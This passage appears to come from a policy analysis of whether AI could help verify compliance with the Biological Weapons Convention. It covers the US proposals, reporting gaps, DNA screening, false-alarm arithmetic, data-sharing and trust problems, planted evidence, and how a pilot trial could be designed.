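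The negotiating record offers less evidence of a new policy. The American proposal in February to concentrate on Articles I and II is ambiguous. Starting with the ban itself is a sensible way to look for a secret weapons programme, but it also fits an old American concern that checking compliance with Article X could expose export controls to challenge. Mahley had refused to give up those controls in 2001. The questions the United States raised in August about the term "legally-binding" matter more, because American governments have resisted binding verification measures since rejecting the protocol.

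A comparison with the previous administration also weakens the case that the US position has changed. In December 2023, under President Biden, the United States submitted a working paper that dealt at least partly with compliance and verification. The Trump administration has not submitted a working paper on its own proposal. This evidence suggests that the United States has adopted a new public aim without accepting any new obligation to reach it.

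A working paper would do the most to change that assessment, if it explained what the system would examine, whose data it would use and who would decide what the results meant. Funding would also help. The Philippines told the Working Group in August 2025 that "budget allocation is the highest form of policy implementation". The United States could pay for a shared system or help fund the proposed forum on verification.

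A trial would require willing participants but no new treaty. The draft report already encourages governments to practise verification measures, which in the past has meant mock inspections. The UNIDIR paper suggests a digital exercise in which states would use AI to search public information and trade data for a simulated violation. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot using confidence-building reports and other public data. The United States could show that it was willing to be checked itself by volunteering its biodefence programme as an early subject.

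The final report's wording on binding measures will show a retreat by the United States only if it insists on removing them. Agreeing that the new forum may discuss such measures would just repeat what it accepted in 2022.

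## Whether AI could verify compliance and be trusted to do so

Any system that governments agreed on in Geneva would still face the difficulty of tracking living organisms. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and a shortfall may mean that some has gone missing. Chemical inspectors can run similar checks. CBW Events explains that this accounting works badly for biological materials because organisms reproduce and die. A laboratory's stock of a bacterium can grow or vanish during ordinary work, so a difference between two counts proves little.

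Inspectors would also have to judge what the work was for. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) describes the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. AI does not remove that difficulty, because it cannot observe intent either and would have to infer a facility's purpose from traces such as purchases, publications, building work and staff records.

AI might be good at combining many weak signs of weaponization. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes looking for such signs in epidemiological, environmental, intelligence and medical data, instead of relying only on lists of dangerous pathogens. But governments would first have to decide what they were checking and how sure they wanted to be. In August 2025 delegates broadly agreed that a verification system should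 cover laboratories, production plants and pathogen collections, but they did not agree on which activities it should cover. More money would not settle these questions because, as CBW Events notes, doubling spending on verification does not double confidence in the result.

### The five uses on the American list

In December 2025, Thomas DiNanno listed five uses of AI, including improving the yearly confidence-building reports and helping governments prepare them. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that only 60 of the 189 states parties had reported every year since 2020. Another 76 had reported in some years and 53 not at all. As of mid-2025, 35 had never filed a report. The study attributes most of the gaps to a lack of staff and continuity. Compiling a report requires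 information on laws, laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence work and disease outbreaks, which several ministries may hold in different formats. A language model could extract the relevant facts, draft the text, and flag laboratories that were in last year's report but are missing from this year's. The study reported that governments had not yet used AI tools for this purpose.

Fuller reports would help with verification but would not be enough to verify compliance. A model can check whether a report agrees with earlier reports and national records, but a dishonest government can file a consistent report. An outside system would also have trouble obtaining the reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites an official count in which 74 of 113 reporting states had restricted access to their reports, leaving 39 open to the public.

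The next use DiNanno proposed was flagging research that might be a cause for concern. This requires searching scientific papers, patents, grant records and genetic databases, and AI could read far more of these, in more languages, than any team of analysts. It could detect, for example, that a busy laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, which might mean that the laboratory had turned to secret work or that it had lost its funding. Such a flag is a reason to ask questions, and it could become part of verification if states agreed on who asks them and who has to answer.

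A dangerous experiment with a peaceful purpose may be unwise but still legal under the convention, so a system trained to find risky science would raise many flags unrelated to compliance.

The fourth item covered measures within each country, including supply-chain monitoring. Export officials would need licence applications, product descriptions and information about buyers. AI can already help them sort applications, and a Korean agency uses such a system for nuclear goods. But Smith and colleagues found that publicly available language models often misclassified products when given a country's control list and a technical description. The lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions, and the models flagged some harmless goods as needing licences and missed some controlled ones. Models have improved quickly, so newer ones may do better. Some companies use a more cautious design, in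 which an engineer answers a series of questions and the software passes difficult cases to a specialist.

Similar tools could monitor laboratory records for unusual withdrawals of samples or unexplained changes in equipment. Drug manufacturers already use AI to detect anomalies in production. Such monitoring could help a government catch a rogue scientist or a careless company. It would be much less useful against a government that was itself breaking the treaty, because that government would control the records.

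Early detection and investigation, which DiNanno placed under the same heading, need data from hospitals, public health laboratories and the pathogen itself. AI could help spot an unusual outbreak, model how it spread, and judge whether someone had engineered the organism. CNTR Monitor, a German review of technology and arms control, describes AI as a promising way to trace an engineered agent to its makers, but warns that the makers might be able to mislead such tools. The results could count as verification evidence within an agreed investigation. The UN secretary-general can already send experts to investigate alleged attacks. But detection alone would not have settled the Sverdlovsk case, because no outsider could inspect the plant.

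The last use of AI that DiNanno named was screening orders for synthetic DNA. The companies that make DNA to order hold the data on which sequences customers want and who those customers are. Current screening mostly compares orders with lists of regulated agents and toxins. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI could also estimate what an unfamiliar sequence does and send worrying orders to a human reviewer. Screening is a preventive measure that could make weapons harder to acquire, but it would not show other governments what a state was doing in its own facilities.

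### Searching public information

The idea closest to Trump's announcement is a system that searches public information for signs of a hidden programme. It could combine the reports and papers already mentioned with satellite images, budgets and procurement notices. Annett and colleagues consider AI useful for finding patterns in such material, provided that it is built for the purpose and outsiders can audit it.

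Smith and colleagues describe this use of AI as still largely conceptual. They compare it with nuclear safeguards, where researchers have trained and tested machine learning models to identify objects and detect movement in surveillance video. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to put cameras inside plants, and software helps them review the footage. An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention would have no such footage and no inspectorate to receive its findings.

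When the Working Group discussed verification in August 2025, some delegations raised concerns about any use of "open sources". According to CBW Events, they did not distinguish between kinds of source, although a satellite image and an anonymous social media post should be treated very differently. One reasonable objection is that a country that publishes its research, budgets and confidence-building reports gives the system more to find fault with than a secretive one does. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that such a system could flag open, wealthy countries too often and miss problems in places with few records. Flagging open countries too often would give governments a reason to publish less.

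### Why most alarms would be false

When violations are rare, most of the facilities an AI system flags can be innocent. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 facilities worth watching are breaking the Convention, and the system flags 90 per cent of the violators and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 9 violators and about 500 innocent facilities, so under 2 per cent of its flags would be right.

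The system still lets investigators start with 509 sites instead of 10,000, and a flagged facility is about 18 times as likely to be a violator as one chosen at random. But a flag is very weak evidence against any particular facility, and the system missed one violator.

People would have to find the 9 violators among the 509. Analysts could dismiss some flags without a site visit, for example after learning that a company had bought fermenters for a new vaccine. For the rest, somebody would need to enter the site to interview staff, audit records and perhaps take samples, and the Convention does not routinely give a right of entry. If a government refused to let anyone in, other states could not confirm their suspicion or rule it out.

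Better data could reduce false alarms. Investigators could also narrow the search to facilities with some further reason for concern. The table shows how each change would affect the same invented case, assuming the narrower group of 1,000 facilities still contains all 10 violators.

| Version of the example | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
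| Original: 10,000 sites, 5% false alarms | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Better data: 10,000 sites, 0.5% false alarms | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Narrower search: 1,000 sites, 5% false alarms | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Both changes: 1,000 sites, 0.5% false alarms | 9 | about 5 | 65% |

The assumption about the narrower group matters a lot because investigators would miss a secret site if they looked only at sites that governments had declared.

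A second, separate check would also help. If it had the original error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, both checks would flag about 8 violators and 25 innocent sites, so about a quarter of the sites flagged twice would be violators. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, a new vaccine plant might look suspicious in both purchase records and satellite images for the same innocent reason.

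Nobody knows how many violators of the convention there are. Developers also have few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from, and the largest, the Soviet one, dates from a time when biology left far fewer digital records. Without more cases, a claim that a system catches 90 per cent of violators would be mostly guesswork.

### Whose system, and whose data

Just before the December 2025 session, Richard Guthrie asked in CBW Events whether the training data for an AI system that governments would share could include secret national information, which might then leak. He also asked whether states would trust the system's conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them.

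Intelligence agencies probably hold some of the best evidence about hidden biological weapons programmes. Without that evidence, an AI system would depend on public sources and whatever states chose to submit. But if the United States trained the system on American intelligence, other governments could not check the material and might reasonably suspect that it reflected American priorities. Whoever ran the system would also choose how suspicious a site had to look before the system flagged it. A lower threshold would lead the system to flag more violators, but also more innocent sites.

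Sharing the model openly would deal with part of this. Each government could examine the same software and run it on the same data, and no country could quietly change the threshold. However, poorer states would need computing power and trained staff to take part on equal terms, and full publication could help a government evade detection. The pilot that Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes would publish summaries of its findings but not the code or models. That might protect the system, but governments would have to trust software they could not inspect.

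Smith and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let parties compare secret or commercial data in encrypted or aggregated form without revealing all of it. These methods could reduce the risk of a leak, but they would not stop a government from leaving out the most important records. States parties also have no agreed rules on what such a system should keep confidential.

Even people with full access to a large model may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer. Developers could require the system to cite its source documents whenever it flags a possible violation, so that analysts could check the facts and challenge the flag more easily. But this would not explain why the system gave those documents so much weight or passed over a similar site elsewhere.

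### False and planted evidence

An open system would also process whatever material people gave it, including fabrications. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* warns that generative AI has made fabrication easier and detection harder in open-source investigations. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* describes the information warfare around recent allegations about chemical and biological weapons, in which one side calls the allegations fake and the other insists they are true. Lentzos and Bowsher, in *CBRN disinformation as strategic weapon*, describe Russian campaigns that aim to erode trust in institutions and scientific expertise, and they consider the damage especially serious for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security.

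False material can reach an AI system even if nobody has aimed it there. The Soufan Center (2026) reported that chatbots' answers had referred to a network of websites promoting Kremlin talking points. The researchers it cited attributed this more to a shortage of credible information on the topics than to deliberate interference with the models. A verification system could face the same shortage where governments restrict access to their reports.

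Developers could check where documents came from and, before anyone relied on the system, hire people to try to deceive it. Smith and colleagues also discuss shared digital ledgers, which record when someone created or changed a document. A ledger can show that nobody has altered a laboratory record since it was entered, but not that the record was true when it was entered.

### Who decides after a flag

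Most specialists who favour AI would use it only for advice. Annett and colleagues write that AI cannot replace human judgement in decisions as serious as a finding of non-compliance. A proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review would give the country concerned a notice with reasons and time to reply in writing. If questions remained, governments could turn to the consultations that Article V already allows.

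The 2001 draft protocol set out similar steps but ended with a possible site visit. Consultations may clear up a clerical error or a misunderstanding, but they are much less likely to settle a serious accusation, because the accused government can describe its facility as it likes and nobody can inspect it. Limiting AI to an advisory role would prevent it from ruling that a country had violated the convention, but the governments that disagree about compliance today would still have to interpret its advice.

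An independent panel of scientists might make the advice more credible. UNIDIR (2026) described one model, the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Speakers at the UNIDIR event, which was about scientific advice in general, thought that openly recording members' disagreements could be more useful than hiding them. A panel reviewing the AI's flags could also record disagreements, so that governments could see when experts interpreted the evidence differently.

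### What a trial would have to show

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year pilot. It would judge the pilot by whether confidence-building reports became more complete and consistent, how many questions the system's flags raised, how many of those questions governments resolved, how many states took part, and whether users found the process fair and not too burdensome. These are sensible measures of whether governments would tolerate the system, but none of them shows whether it can find a violation.

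A test of accuracy would need cases with known answers. Organisers could mix simulated violations with ordinary records, hide the answers from the operators, and count how many violations the system found. They should give human analysts the same material and time, since an AI system that does no better than the analysts adds only speed. They would also have to compare results between rich and poor countries, and between states that publish a lot and those that publish little.

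Governments could volunteer sites to help measure the system's false alarm rate, but many sites would be needed. If the system raised no false alarms at 300 innocent sites, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate was below about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 100 false alarms among the 10,000 facilities in the example. The system's ability to detect weapons programmes would be harder to measure, because governments that volunteer are unlikely to be hiding any. The organisers would have to rely on simulations, which may not resemble how a state behaves when it is trying to avoid discovery.

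The trial should also test what happens after the system flags a site. Organisers could send teams on practice visits to a mix of flagged and unflagged sites without telling them which were which. If the teams found more unanswered questions at the flagged sites, governments would have some evidence that the system could direct inspectors to the right places. Governments would also learn how much access the inspectors needed to get answers.
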